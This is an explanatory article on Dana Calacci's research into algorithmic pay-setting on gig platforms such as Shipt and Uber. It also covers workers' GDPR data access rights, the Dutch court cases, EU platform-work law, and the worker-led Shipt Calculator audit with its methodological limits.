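# Dana Calacci on algorithmic management, transparency and workers' data rights

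## Why Calacci sees algorithmic management as a question of power

Dana Calacci is a computer scientist who studies how companies' data collection and software affect communities, especially workers. She received her doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab in 2023, did postdoctoral research at Princeton University and is now an assistant professor at Pennsylvania State University. She also helps direct the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research group that gathers data from gig workers and uses it to investigate the software behind their pay and schedules. Her Penn State profile lists "Data Rights as Labor Rights" among her research interests. She published her dissertation and earlier papers under the name Dan Calacci.

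A company that manages people through software ends up holding almost all the information about their work. Calacci's central claim is that controlling this information also gives the company power over the terms of the work. She developed the argument for app-based delivery and driving but expects it to apply much more widely.

### How software manages work

Algorithmic management is the use of software and collected data to assign, price, monitor or evaluate work that a human manager would otherwise direct. *Algorithmic Management*, an article in a journal of Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, traces the concept to Lee and colleagues, who in 2015 described how Uber and Lyft managed workers they did not employ. Both companies are platforms, meaning that their apps match workers with paid tasks. When a passenger orders a ride, the app, rather than a supervisor, picks a driver, calculates the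 driver's pay and sends an offer. It also records whether the driver accepts, along with the route, the time and the rating. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, lists five features that researchers usually attribute to such systems: continuous monitoring, ongoing assessment, automatic decisions, interaction with a system instead of a person, and low transparency.

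Platforms usually treat their workers as independent contractors, people in business for themselves who sell the company a service. Marketplace's *Shipt gig workers boycott new pay algorithm* (2020) reported that shoppers at Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, receive a payment for each job and no salary or hourly wage. Veena Dubal, a law professor who has interviewed rideshare drivers, told the public radio station WFDD (2023) that firms cannot tell contractors what to do or where to go, so they use pay to influence their behaviour. Pay therefore partly replaces a supervisor's instructions, which is one reason Calacci focuses so much on how platforms calculate it.

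### From records to control

In the conference paper *Organizing in the End of Employment* (2022), Calacci explained in general terms why many workers know so little about their own conditions and argued that they should share data. She and her doctoral adviser, Alex Pentland, followed the same reasoning in *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (2022). They observed that for many platform workers, only the platform holds the data they would need to contest their pay, and the data flow in one direction, from worker to firm. A driver can look up past trips and log GPS positions on a phone, but cannot see what the company offered other drivers.

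Calacci uses the term information asymmetry for this gap between what a company knows about pay and work and what its workers can find out. Her dissertation (*Centering Communities in Research and Technology Design*) extends the idea beyond work to neighbourhoods and online platforms, where private firms can understand a community's behaviour far better than the community itself can. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for food couriers, whose platforms have vast data on their behaviour and give them only minimal instructions.

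The company can also change the rules without notice. When it updates the pay formula on its servers, workers may learn of the change only from their earnings. In 2020, for instance, Shipt replaced a simple published formula with one that shoppers could not reconstruct.

Suppose a shopper then earns less in October than in September. The orders may have been smaller, the traffic may have been lighter, or the company may have changed the formula. One person's job history does not show which explanation is right. Calacci and Pentland conclude that workers cannot draw meaningful inferences about a new pay algorithm "in the individual context". That is slightly too strong for Shipt, where the old formula was public. Tech Brew (2020) reported that shoppers could easily verify their pay under it, so they could still work out what any order would have paid before the change. But this comparison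 does not show how the new formula works or whether other shoppers have also lost money. It also becomes less useful over time, as the old formula stops being a sensible benchmark.

Earlier workers faced a similar problem. Under scientific management, which Frederick Winslow Taylor pioneered in the early twentieth century, employers used time studies of individual tasks to set wages and presented the results as objective. Unions fought back partly with information. Calacci and Pentland draw on a survey by Khovanskaya and colleagues of union manuals from 1947 to 1967. The manuals advised unions to obtain the data behind wage rates, to review the employer's studies and write counter-reports, and to be selective about taking part in management's decisions. This took organisation and expertise, and unions struggled to find technically trained staff.

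Platform workers start from a weaker position than unionised employees. US federal labour law protects collective bargaining for employees but not for independent contractors. Platform workers also work apart from one another and compete for the same jobs, which makes couriers selective about what they share, according to *When Data Becomes Judgment*. Unionised employees can negotiate rules on software into their contracts. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveyed union members about such provisions.

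Contractors can still organise. Shipt shoppers went on strike in Birmingham, Alabama, in October 2020, and a drivers' union in Colorado helped to build FairFare, a tool that pools drivers' trip data. Samantha Dalal, one of FairFare's researchers, explained its purpose in Princeton's *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*, saying that unions should have the same access to workers' pay data that platforms already have. These groups had to assemble for themselves the kind of records that the union manuals told negotiators to get from the employer.

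Calacci's conclusion about power follows from these conditions. If one side holds the records and can change the rules unseen, and the other has no organisation able to check, the first side sets the terms and the second can only accept them or leave. Her July 2024 article on Shipt for *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Shipt's Pay Algorithm Squeezed Gig Workers. They Fought Back*, adds that companies that rely on gig workers have an interest in keeping their algorithms opaque. The argument does not really depend on this motive, because workers would be just as unable to check their pay if a company kept its formula secret only to protect it from competitors.

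### Pay set from data about the worker

In April 2025 Calacci gave a lecture on what happens when the hidden pay formula is not the same for every worker. Penn State's *April 23 lecture will explore AI's role in reshaping worker pay* (2025) summarised her thesis that companies now use personal data to set wages dynamically, in place of predictable pay or agreements. In the abstract, Penn State's *How AI is Reshaping Your Paycheck*, she described preliminary evidence that platforms "appear to optimize workers' pay in real time" in ways that undermine equal pay for equal work. The evidence came from a large dataset built with rideshare workers and organisers.

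The lecture builds on scholarship about what Dubal calls algorithmic wage discrimination. CBS News, reporting on Dubal's research, said the data involved include where contractors live, when and where they work, how much they aim to earn and which jobs they tend to accept. The last of these matters most, because each time a driver accepts or refuses an offer, the choice reveals something about the driver's reservation wage, which is economists' term for the lowest pay at which someone will take a job. A platform that learns this figure can offer little more than that.

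Personalised pay would make the information problem much worse. Workers paid by the same hidden formula can compare their pay and perhaps work the formula out. If each driver has a separate rate, comparing pay shows only that it differs, and drivers have no common rate to bargain over.

Uber denies this. San Francisco Public Press reported that the company rejected suggestions that its fares are personalised or manipulated. More Perfect Union's *Here’s What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers* describes a simple test with seven drivers in one room. Over about 45 minutes, Uber offered them the same ride 46 times, and on 29 of those occasions at least one driver received a lower offer than another. When only two drivers' offers differed, the gap was seven cents. The test shows that offers for the same ride can differ, but it doesn't show why.

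The most direct attempt to find the reason is *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2026), a draft that its author, Jyotsana Kala, labels preliminary. Kala, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, used the Observatory's data to study 1.9 million trips by 647 Uber drivers. In 2022 Uber replaced fixed rates per mile and minute with algorithmic pay. Markets switched at different times and some states kept the old rates, so Kala could compare drivers in markets that had switched with drivers in markets that had not. After accounting for differences between trips and between drivers, she found that base pay fell by about $1 a trip, or 6.3%. It fell further for drivers who rarely turned down offers, as one would expect if the algorithm had learned who would accept less.

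This is good evidence that something other than demand affects pay, but it is indirect. The data do not include the offers that drivers refused, so Kala infers the mechanism from a pattern in completed trips. The pattern is also modest. For a typical driver, a rejection rate ten percentage points lower went with an extra loss of about $14 a month. Kala needed almost two million trips to isolate a change of one dollar, which lends support to Calacci's point about how little a single driver can detect.

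### What is known beyond the apps

Calacci has long expected algorithmic management to spread. *Organizing in the End of Employment* predicts that information asymmetry will probably reach knowledge work, and in a 2022 interview with the Internet Health Report she said that algorithmic management was "spreading rapidly to every industry". Her 2025 abstract claims that pay set by inference has already begun to move beyond gig work.

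The broad prediction has held up well. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, reported that 42% of surveyed employers in the European Union already use AI for staffing decisions. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, described an OECD survey in which 67% of firms in the United States, but only 4% of European ones, used software to penalise workers. Most of the tools are not AI. European firms can presumably buy similar software, so the gap suggests that its spread is not automatic.

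The evidence for personalised wages in ordinary jobs is much thinner. Sheera (2026), in *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data*, cites a 2025 finding by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, that technology vendors are exporting the ride-hailing model to other sectors. This shows that the product is for sale, but not how many employers have bought it or whose pay has changed. *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), a policy memo by Wilneida Negrón for the Federation of American Scientists, treats algorithmic pay-setting as established in app work. In other jobs, Negrón writes, it usually works through the settings of payroll, timekeeping and scheduling systems rather than as a separate tool. Examples include an automatic deduction, an edited time record, or a flag that determines who qualifies for a bonus. Such settings can reduce a worker's pay without any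 estimate of what that worker would accept, so they fit Calacci's account of hidden rules but are not in themselves evidence of personalised wages.

### The platforms' case, and what it leaves standing

The platforms can reasonably defend variable pay on the grounds that jobs vary. Shipt's old formula based pay on the value of the order, so a shopper could earn the same for one expensive item as for thirty cheap ones. Shipt said that its new formula, which included factors such as driving distance and shopping time, would match pay more closely to effort. Platforms also argue that changing prices bring drivers to where passengers are. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, opposes the practice but acknowledges that it is familiar from concert and airline tickets.

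Kala's draft gives this defence some support. After Uber's switch, passengers paid $2.88 less per trip and drivers waited 1.68 minutes less between trips. The average trip in the sample lasts about 16 minutes and the average wait is about 17, so the shorter wait frees roughly 5% of a driver's time. If drivers fill that time with more trips, they make up for most of the 6.3% cut, ignoring the extra fuel. British evidence is less favourable to Uber. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns and colleagues studied 258 drivers and 1.5 million trips and found that pay was lower and less predictable after dynamic pricing began.

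Lyft answers complaints about pay by pointing to flexibility, since workers can reject jobs that pay too little. Shipt told Modern Retail, for *Shipt shoppers are the latest entrants*, that it shows shoppers a pay range with a guaranteed minimum, the address and the full list of items before they decide. Many workers value this freedom. Shaf Hussain, a London courier who told the Green European Journal that gig work means "zero rights and zero protection", also doubted that he could ever work for someone again, and liked having no human boss. Calacci's argument is compatible with this, because a courier can prefer the job to an office and still want to know how the app works out the pay. Being able to turn down a bad order also doesn't help a shopper find out whether the formula changed last week.

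Calacci's argument about power needs only the claim that opacity deprives workers of the means to check or contest their pay. Much of the dispute confuses this with the claim that opacity lowers average pay, for which the evidence is mixed. Her argument would hold even if opacity did not lower average pay, and her own data from Shipt come close to showing that it does not. Average pay per order rose under the new formula, while 41% of the workers in the study took an unannounced pay cut. Shipt had told Modern Retail that shopper pay remained "stable throughout the transition". That may well have been fair as a statement about averages, but a shopper whose pay had fallen could not tell whether it was true of anyone else.

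## Data access rights and the case for collective control

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, anyone, including a platform worker, can demand a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. Calacci wants workers to use this right but thinks it falls well short of giving them a say in how companies use the data.

### How a worker requests data

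An Uber driver can ask the company what data it holds about them by sending a subject access request. Article 15 of the GDPR requires the company to say whether it processes data about the driver and, if so, to provide access to the data. The company must also disclose automated decision-making and give meaningful information about its logic. Article 20 lets the driver ask for some of the data in a machine-readable form, which another organisation can then analyse. Article 22 restricts the use of software alone to make decisions with serious consequences, such as closing a driver's account. If the company refuses a request or sends too little, the driver can complain to a regulator or go to court.

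The replies are often disappointing. Veena Dubal's *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, reports that some companies send files in formats nobody can analyse and others leave out the categories of data most relevant to working conditions. Uber gave drivers telematics data, which record how a vehicle moves, in 2019 but not in 2020 or 2021. The drivers could not tell whether Uber had stopped collecting the data or only stopped releasing them.

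Workers in the United States have fewer data rights to invoke because the country has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. Dubal describes the California Privacy Rights Act, modelled on the European law, as the most developed data-rights law for American workers. Workers in other states depend on whatever their state provides, such as Colorado's rules on what platforms must disclose to drivers. Requesting data can also be riskier for American workers, because most have no default protection against being dismissed without just cause. Employers in the EU generally need such a cause, and a data request does not qualify.

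### Worker Info Exchange and the Dutch courts

James Farrar, a British Uber driver, discovered the value of his records when Uber used them against him. In 2016 he and a fellow driver, Yaseen Aslam, brought a case arguing that Uber had wrongly classified them as self-employed. Uber replied that Farrar behaved like a small businessman and, as Dubal recounts, pointed to a week in which he had worked 91 hours and refused 60% of the rides it sent him. The drivers won in the UK Supreme Court in February 2021. By then Farrar had founded Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests data on behalf of gig workers. Each driver signs an affidavit allowing it to request and receive their data, and it can then combine the data of drivers who agree to share it. Some drivers have got their jobs back with its help.

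When Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola sent incomplete replies, Worker Info Exchange and the App Drivers and Couriers Union helped about a dozen drivers sue them. The cases went to Amsterdam because both companies had their European headquarters in the Netherlands. Calacci and Pentland date the first judgments to May 2021, but Pitane Blue, a transport news site, had already reported them in March, the month after the Supreme Court's ruling.

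Those judgments gave the drivers only part of what they wanted. The court ordered both companies to hand over more data and rejected Uber's claim that the drivers were abusing the GDPR. But the court also let Uber blur the start and end points of trips to protect passengers, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. The drivers' organisations also objected to having to prove that a decision was automated before they could demand an explanation.

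The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour in three linked cases. One concerned the Uber systems that match drivers with passengers and set the base pay for each trip. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the court gave Uber one month to grant the drivers' requests or face a penalty, and held that a PDF does not count as machine-readable. Ola had to explain how it calculated a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" for each driver and how it allocated journeys, including the main criteria and the role of each. The court rejected both companies' trade secrecy arguments. In the third case, about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, it found that the human reviews Uber relied on were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

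The drivers won but got little usable information. In October 2023 a Dutch court found that Uber had still not properly explained the dismissal of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. When asked how it allocated journeys, Ola listed factors including cancellation history, the car's fuel type and the fraud score. It introduced the list with "such as" and gave no weights, so a driver could not tell which factors mattered or whether the list was complete. In January 2025 Dubal wrote that Uber had yet to provide adequate information about pay and work allocation. The Dutch data protection regulator had meanwhile fined Uber €10 million, partly because drivers had no easy way to make access requests, as CDP Institute's *Uber has been fined €10 million* (2024) reported.

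### What 258 drivers' files revealed

The raw records have been more useful than the companies' explanations. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, the British study of Uber pay, Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange for two years and analysed the replies to 258 drivers' data requests. The replies covered trips from 2016 to 2024. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files with no number linking payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by timestamp. This let them recover the passenger's fare, which Uber had removed from drivers' weekly earnings reports when it introduced dynamic pricing in 2023.

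Drivers also shaped the research questions. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a job until the drop-off, but an employment tribunal had counted all the time a driver is logged in and available. One participant called the graph based on the tribunal's definition "the real line". Binns and colleagues therefore calculated hourly pay under both definitions. They also calculated Uber's take rate, the share of the passenger's fare that the company keeps.

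| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's take rate, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's take rate, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per hour on trip, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it. They account for inflation but not for fuel, insurance or other costs. The revenue figures cover January 2020 to February 2022 and March 2023 to October 2024.

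Uber had said that its average share of fares remained stable, which was true of the mean. But it now takes a larger percentage of expensive fares than of cheap ones. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The mean of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber has kept £17 out of £50, or 34%. A weekly or monthly average of these percentages can therefore stay the same while Uber keeps more of the money. On some trips Uber took over half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

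Of the 114 drivers with records for every month of the two years around the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. To test how well experience still helped drivers predict their pay, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict the next year's pay. They scored it by R-squared, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023, far worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2023 then scored 0.89 for 2024, so the new pay system had a pattern that someone with enough data could learn.

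The 258 volunteers come from about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers with grievances may have been more likely to sign up. The number of drivers and the demand for rides also changed over the same period, so the study cannot show how much of the fall in hourly pay was due to dynamic pricing. The finding about take rates is firmer because the new pricing varies Uber's share from trip to trip by design.

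### Why Calacci wants more than access

In 2022, before the appeal rulings and the Uber study, Calacci and Pentland called these requests an effective way to obtain data that employers already hold, and praised Worker Info Exchange as perhaps the leader in the field. But they wrote that requests "fall short as a singular strategy" for workers who want to organise around data.

They give several reasons. Companies comply poorly, as the Dutch cases later confirmed. Analyzing the data takes skill. To challenge one driver's deactivation, for example, Worker Info Exchange had to compare the location records from the driver's phone with a separate log of the device's activity. And one person's file, like one Shipt shopper's earnings, cannot show how a new pay rule affects a whole workforce.

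The remaining reason is that the records reflect management's perspective, because the company decides what to collect, how to label it and how long to keep it. In the British study's data, for example, the "original fare" field no longer matched what passengers paid from February 2022 until dynamic pricing began a year later. The researchers therefore have no take rates for the year before the change they wanted to study.

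Pooling requests largely solves the problem of the single file. Outside help can supply the skill, and Binns and colleagues built a tool that let Worker Info Exchange's non-technical staff process the files themselves. Regulators can at least punish poor compliance. But combining files will not recover data that the company never recorded. For that, workers need some influence over what the company collects. Platform workers have begun to sketch what they would want. In *You are you and the app. There's nobody else*, a design study by Stein, Vizgirda and colleagues, they took apart Uber's scheme for organising driver data and designed alternatives.

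Calacci and Pentland concluded that workers need "a collective leveraging of data rights". Worker Info Exchange does this, but it has to get permission from each worker by affidavit.

### From access to co-determination

Calacci extended the argument with Jake Stein, who later co-wrote the British study of Uber pay. In *From access to understanding*, Calacci and Stein (2023) observe that a company's use of data now often defines the basic conditions of work, especially in the gig economy. Existing law mainly protects workers' privacy and gives rights to each data subject separately, but they argue that workers' core interest in their data is "to collectively exert greater agency and control at work". They conclude that regulation of workplace data should largely be a matter of workplace governance and co-determination, meaning a legal right of workers or their representatives to share in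 certain decisions.

If a delivery company decided to stop paying couriers for time spent waiting at restaurants, an access request might show a courier how long she waited and what she earned. A privacy claim might stop the company from tracking her after work. Neither would let couriers take part in deciding whether waiting should be paid. Co-determination over pay systems would require the company to settle that question with their representatives. If the company did not already record waiting time, couriers could also ask it to start, which they cannot do through an access request.

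Europe already has versions of what Calacci and Stein propose. According to a paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, labour law in most EU countries gives workers' representatives rights to information and consultation. In Austria, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg, these rights sometimes extend to co-determination over the introduction of new technologies. Article 88 of the GDPR also lets countries adopt specific rules for data at work, so data protection law allows such measures but does not require them. In a talk at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, Calacci said that most data and AI regulation in the United States and the EU either excludes workers or fails to meet their needs.

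### Would co-determination stop harmful practices?

Dubal agrees with much of this diagnosis but doubts that better information will help workers much. She argues that consent means little to someone who needs the job and that transparency is useful mainly for catching employers who break the law. Personalised pay is generally lawful as long as it stays above the minimum wage and does not disadvantage a protected group, so a driver who learned exactly how the system worked would still have no legal claim.

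The rules may also have changed by the time workers understand them. Farrar told Dubal, "We understand the logic and then the rule changes." Dubal adds that some systems compare workers with one another, so a driver who works as before can earn less because other drivers have changed how they work. She proposes prohibiting the practices that cause harm.

Co-determination answers part of this objection, because representatives with a veto can reject a practice even if it is lawful. If the veto also covers later changes, the company cannot alter the formula without their consent once they have understood it. But the result depends on bargaining strength. A works council that fears job losses might accept personalised pay in return for something else, whereas a legal ban would protect workers even if their representatives are weak or absent.

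Legal bans and collective negotiation can work together, much as unions negotiate wages above a legal minimum. Whether pay should rise at busy times is a reasonable subject for negotiation, since workers disagree about it and many benefit. Pay based on the least each worker would accept is a stronger candidate for a ban, because it is much harder to see what workers as a group gain from it. Even with a ban, someone would need access to the records to check whether companies complied.

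### Workers with no one to bargain for them

Co-determination also requires a body to represent workers, and many American gig workers have no recognised union or works council because they are contractors, whom federal bargaining law does not cover. TechEquity (2025), a US advocacy group, describes collective bargaining as the main way workers have won binding rules on workplace technology, and says that American labour law limits access to it even for employees. The abstract of Calacci and Stein's article refers to workers negotiating "their employment agreements", but many of the gig workers at the centre of their argument have no such agreements.

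Europe has a milder form of the same problem. According to Dubal, about 77% of workers across the EU do not belong to a union. Platform workers' employment status also remains contested. Eurofound reports that in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees, in a case a Dutch union brought to have the taxi industry's collective agreement cover them.

Co-determination for American contractors would require at least two reforms, first to give a body the right to represent them and then to give that body powers over data. An association without legal recognition cannot make a company negotiate, but it can still pool records, publish what it finds and embarrass the company. Calacci's Princeton talk describes workers using existing laws and technology to apply this kind of pressure.

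### European law in December 2026

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, moves some way towards what Calacci and Stein want. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that affect their earnings, assignments and accounts without waiting for a request. They must also assess the effects of these systems every two years and share the results with workers and their representatives. Workers gain the right to contest significant decisions and have a human review them. The directive bars platforms from processing certain data, including data about a worker's emotional or psychological state.

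The directive does not provide for co-determination, however. It encourages platforms to consult workers' representatives, but consultation does not usually include a power to refuse, and many platform workers have no representatives. Dubal also points out that the directive does not ban automated pay-setting and leaves each platform to assess its own systems.

All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to put even these rules into national law, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) found in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating bills. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, which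 Haász (2026) lists alongside those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Until the other countries act, most of the 43 million people who work through apps in the EU will still depend heavily on the GDPR.

The GDPR may become less useful to workers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to make it cheaper to comply with EU digital law, as Rijo explains in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). One amendment would let a company charge a fee for an access request, or refuse it, if the person "exploits the rights conferred by the GDPR for purposes other than data protection". The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung wants legislators to reject this change, arguing that access is a right in itself.

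Companies reasonably complain about the cost of answering requests, which can mean assembling dozens of files. But the proposed test fits workers' requests badly. A driver who wants to check her pay, prove that she is an employee or help her union negotiate has a purpose other than privacy. Pooled requests would be especially vulnerable because organisations like Worker Info Exchange openly state why they want the data. In 2021, an Amsterdam court rejected Uber's argument that such requests abuse the GDPR. The amendment would give that argument a basis in the text of the law. Courts would then have to decide how to treat mixed motives, such as when a driver wants both to correct an error in her record and to use it in a pay dispute.

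The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council opposes another of the Commission's changes, a narrower definition of personal data. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of the European Parliament. For now, a driver can still request her data to use in bargaining. If the clause on access requests survives, pay records that workers collect themselves will become more valuable, because companies cannot withhold them.

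## Worker-led audits and the Shipt Calculator

Workers who cannot get usable records from a company can try to assemble their own. In a worker-led audit, workers provide the questions and data for an investigation of a company's algorithm. Calacci's best-documented early example is the Shipt Calculator, a text-message tool she built in 2020 with Shipt shoppers and Coworker.org, a non-profit that helps workers organise.

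### Research that starts from workers' questions

Calacci and Pentland present the Calculator as a case of digital workerism, by which they mean research with digital tools in which workers set the questions and are left able to keep investigating. The questions need not concern software; one of their examples is whether everyone gets enough break time. Researchers can meet the second condition by, for example, leaving workers with free software that organisers can run without them.

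The name comes from *operaismo*, or workerism, a movement of Italian Marxists who in the 1960s studied factories through workers' own experience of them. In *Digital Workerism*, Englert, Woodcock and Cant applied the approach to Uber and insisted that research should accompany organising. Calacci and Pentland put more weight on tools. If understanding a pay formula takes thousands of pay records, workers also need software to collect and read them.

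### From screenshots to text messages

Willy Solis, a shopper in Dallas, had joined Shipt partly because its pay was predictable. He told Asher-Schapiro (2020), in *Rage against the machine*, that he used to work 50 to 70 hours a week and reliably earn $1,200 to $1,300. Under the new formula, he never knew how much he would earn from a delivery.

Shipt's app let shoppers view their past orders but not export them, so Solis and other organisers asked shoppers for screenshots of their pay histories and typed the details of each order into a spreadsheet. This took many hours, since some shoppers had completed hundreds of orders. It also left the organisers no practical way to tell contributors anything about their own pay.

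Calacci joined them in the summer of 2020. She wrote a script that used optical character recognition, which turns a picture of text into text, to read the screenshots. She then offered to build either a website or a texting bot. The organisers much preferred the bot, because many platform workers do not own a computer and a bot would be easier to maintain. They edited its messages with the researchers in a shared document. Over several video calls, the two groups also agreed on five questions:

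- How had Shipt introduced the new formula?
- Did it change pay, and by how much?
- How many workers did it affect?
- Did some lose more than others?
- What did shoppers earn per hour?

A shopper texted the bot the name of their metropolitan area, then sent screenshots. The software extracted the value, pay, tip and delivery date of each order and stored them in an online database. According to *Shopper Transparency Calculator 2.0* (2020), the tool's instruction page, anyone who had sent ten orders could text "PAY" to compare their average pay with pay under the old formula, "TIPS" to see how much of their income came from tips, or "METRO" for average pay in their area. "EXPORT" returned a file of the shopper's own data and "DELETE" erased it. The organisers and researchers had decided early on that contributors should get something useful back.

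### Working out what an order would have paid

The screenshots did not show which formula Shipt had used for an order. Calacci and Pentland could infer it because Shipt had published the old one:

Old pay = $5 + 7.5% of the order total

They calculated what the old formula would have paid for each order. They labelled the order old-formula if the shopper had received exactly that amount, and new-formula otherwise. One order came to $187.55. The old formula would have paid $5 plus $14.07, or $19.07. The shopper received $14.00 before the tip, which is $5.07, or 27%, less. Another order, for $170.03, paid $17.75, exactly the old rate.

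The method compares what each new-formula order paid with what the same order would have paid under the old formula. New-formula orders paid $13.58 on average and old-formula orders $12.36, but some of that $1.22 gap could be because the new-formula orders were larger. Using this method, Calacci and Pentland found that the average worker gained $0.57 an order.

### What the orders showed

By October 2020 the tool had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. Calacci and Pentland removed records that looked wrong and workers who had sent fewer than ten orders, which left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. Shipt had paid 3,119 of these orders under the new formula.

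Workers' results varied widely around the average gain of $0.57. About 41% earned less than they would have under the old formula, and half of those lost at least 10%. Almost a third earned more. The paper mostly gives the share who lost pay as 41% but once as 42%, a difference that one person could account for in a sample of 140. It also calls the $0.57 gain an 8% increase, although $0.57 is only about 4% of average order pay. The 8% may be an average of each worker's percentage change.

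Calacci and Pentland found no pattern in which shoppers switched to the new formula or when. Some were on it by February, others still received the old rate in mid-October, and a few alternated between the two.

Workers who lost money tended to lose it every week from August to October. Coworker.org (2020), in *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, took this as a sign that the losses were not due to chance, because random errors in estimating effort would have spread them evenly. That inference is fair, but one would also expect steady losses if the formula worked as Shipt described. A shopper who regularly buys a few expensive items for customers close to the shop would earn less every week once pay followed effort instead of price. The tool did not collect the number of items or the distance driven, so the audit could not tell this explanation apart from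 a less benign one. Location did not help with this either, because the researchers found no link between a worker's state and the change in pay.

### Why the published samples differ

Coworker.org released its report on 15 October 2020, two days before shoppers began a three-day boycott of Shipt. The report has a larger sample than the 2022 paper. A third set of numbers appears in an extract from Calacci's write-up at the time, which the MIT Media Lab published as *Bargaining with the algorithm*.

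| Source | Workers | Orders | Share earning less | Average change per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coworker.org, October 2020 | 213 | 6,503 | 41% | Slight gain |
| Calacci, 2020 extract | 94 | 3,475 | 41% | +$0.99 |
| Calacci and Pentland, 2022 | 140 | 5,271 | 41% or 42% | +$0.57 |

Coworker.org counted everything in the shared database, whereas the 2022 paper includes only the records that passed its checks. Calacci's extract covers submissions from 20 August, the day the team released a version of the bot that fixed its major bugs. Coworker.org had 213 workers and the paper had 201 before filtering, so filtering does not explain that difference. The organisers may have included pay records collected by hand before the bot existed.

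The share of workers who lost money barely changes across the three samples. This is only mildly reassuring, because the samples overlap heavily and so don't confirm the result independently.

Coworker.org also reported that more than 60% of shoppers earned less in the week of 7 October and suggested that pay under the new formula was falling. One week of data is weak evidence of a trend, and organisers were preparing the boycott at the time, which could have changed who sent in screenshots.

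### How far the findings reach

The comparison is strong for the orders in the sample, because anyone with the order total can recalculate the old pay without assuming anything about how the new formula works. It is harder to draw conclusions about other shoppers.

Shipt had more than 200,000 shoppers, so the study covered fewer than one in a thousand, but the main problem is how organisers recruited them. If Calacci and Pentland had picked 140 shoppers at random, a result of 41% would imply a true figure between about 33% and 49%, which would still be a serious finding. Instead, organisers recruited participants through social media and worker forums and deliberately presented the tool as part of their campaign, so shoppers who suspected a pay cut had more reason to take part. The study therefore cannot show that 41% of all Shipt workers lost pay, and headlines about "40% of workers" overstated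 its findings.

Misread screenshots are another source of error. The software sometimes dropped a digit and turned a $16 payment into $6. Because the method labels every unexpected amount as new-formula pay, this mistake could make an ordinary old-formula order look like a $10 pay cut. To guard against this, Calacci and Pentland kept only orders where pay and tip added up to the recorded total payment. They also excluded orders that paid more than $55 before tips or had a total above $500.

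These checks would miss some mistakes. If the software read a $100 order as $10, the pay and tip would still add up, but the calculated old pay would fall from $12.50 to $5.75, and the shopper would seem to have gained $6.75. Errors can push the result in either direction. They seem unlikely to produce losses for the same people week after week, unless the software had trouble with particular phones, which did happen during testing.

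The data also contain only orders that shoppers accepted. If shoppers turned down the worst offers under the new formula, the audit would understate how much lower the formula's offers were. The audit compares pay per order, so it does not show whether a shopper's weekly income rose or fell.

### Shipt's response

Shipt spokesperson Molly Snyder rejected the findings, saying in The Verge's *Some Shipt workers report seeing lower pay under new effort-based model* (2020) that the report was "not an accurate representation" of how the company paid its shoppers. She said average earnings, including promotional pay and tips, remained above $21 an order. Snyder acknowledged to Asher-Schapiro that some orders might pay less and others more, but said overall pay was consistent. She described the strikers as a "very small, vocal minority".

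Shipt was right that the participants might not be typical, but they do not seem to have been unusually badly paid. With tips, they averaged about $24 an order under the new formula, slightly more than the national average of $21.97 that Shipt gave to Human Rights Watch (2020) for September.

However, a steady average does not contradict the finding that some workers lost pay. Drew Ambrogi, a campaigner at Coworker.org, said in Gizmodo's *Shipt’s ‘Effort-Based’ Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows* that a change that cuts the pay of 40% of people is not a pay raise. Shipt's figure also includes customer tips. If tips had risen during the pandemic, the total could have held steady while Shipt itself paid less.

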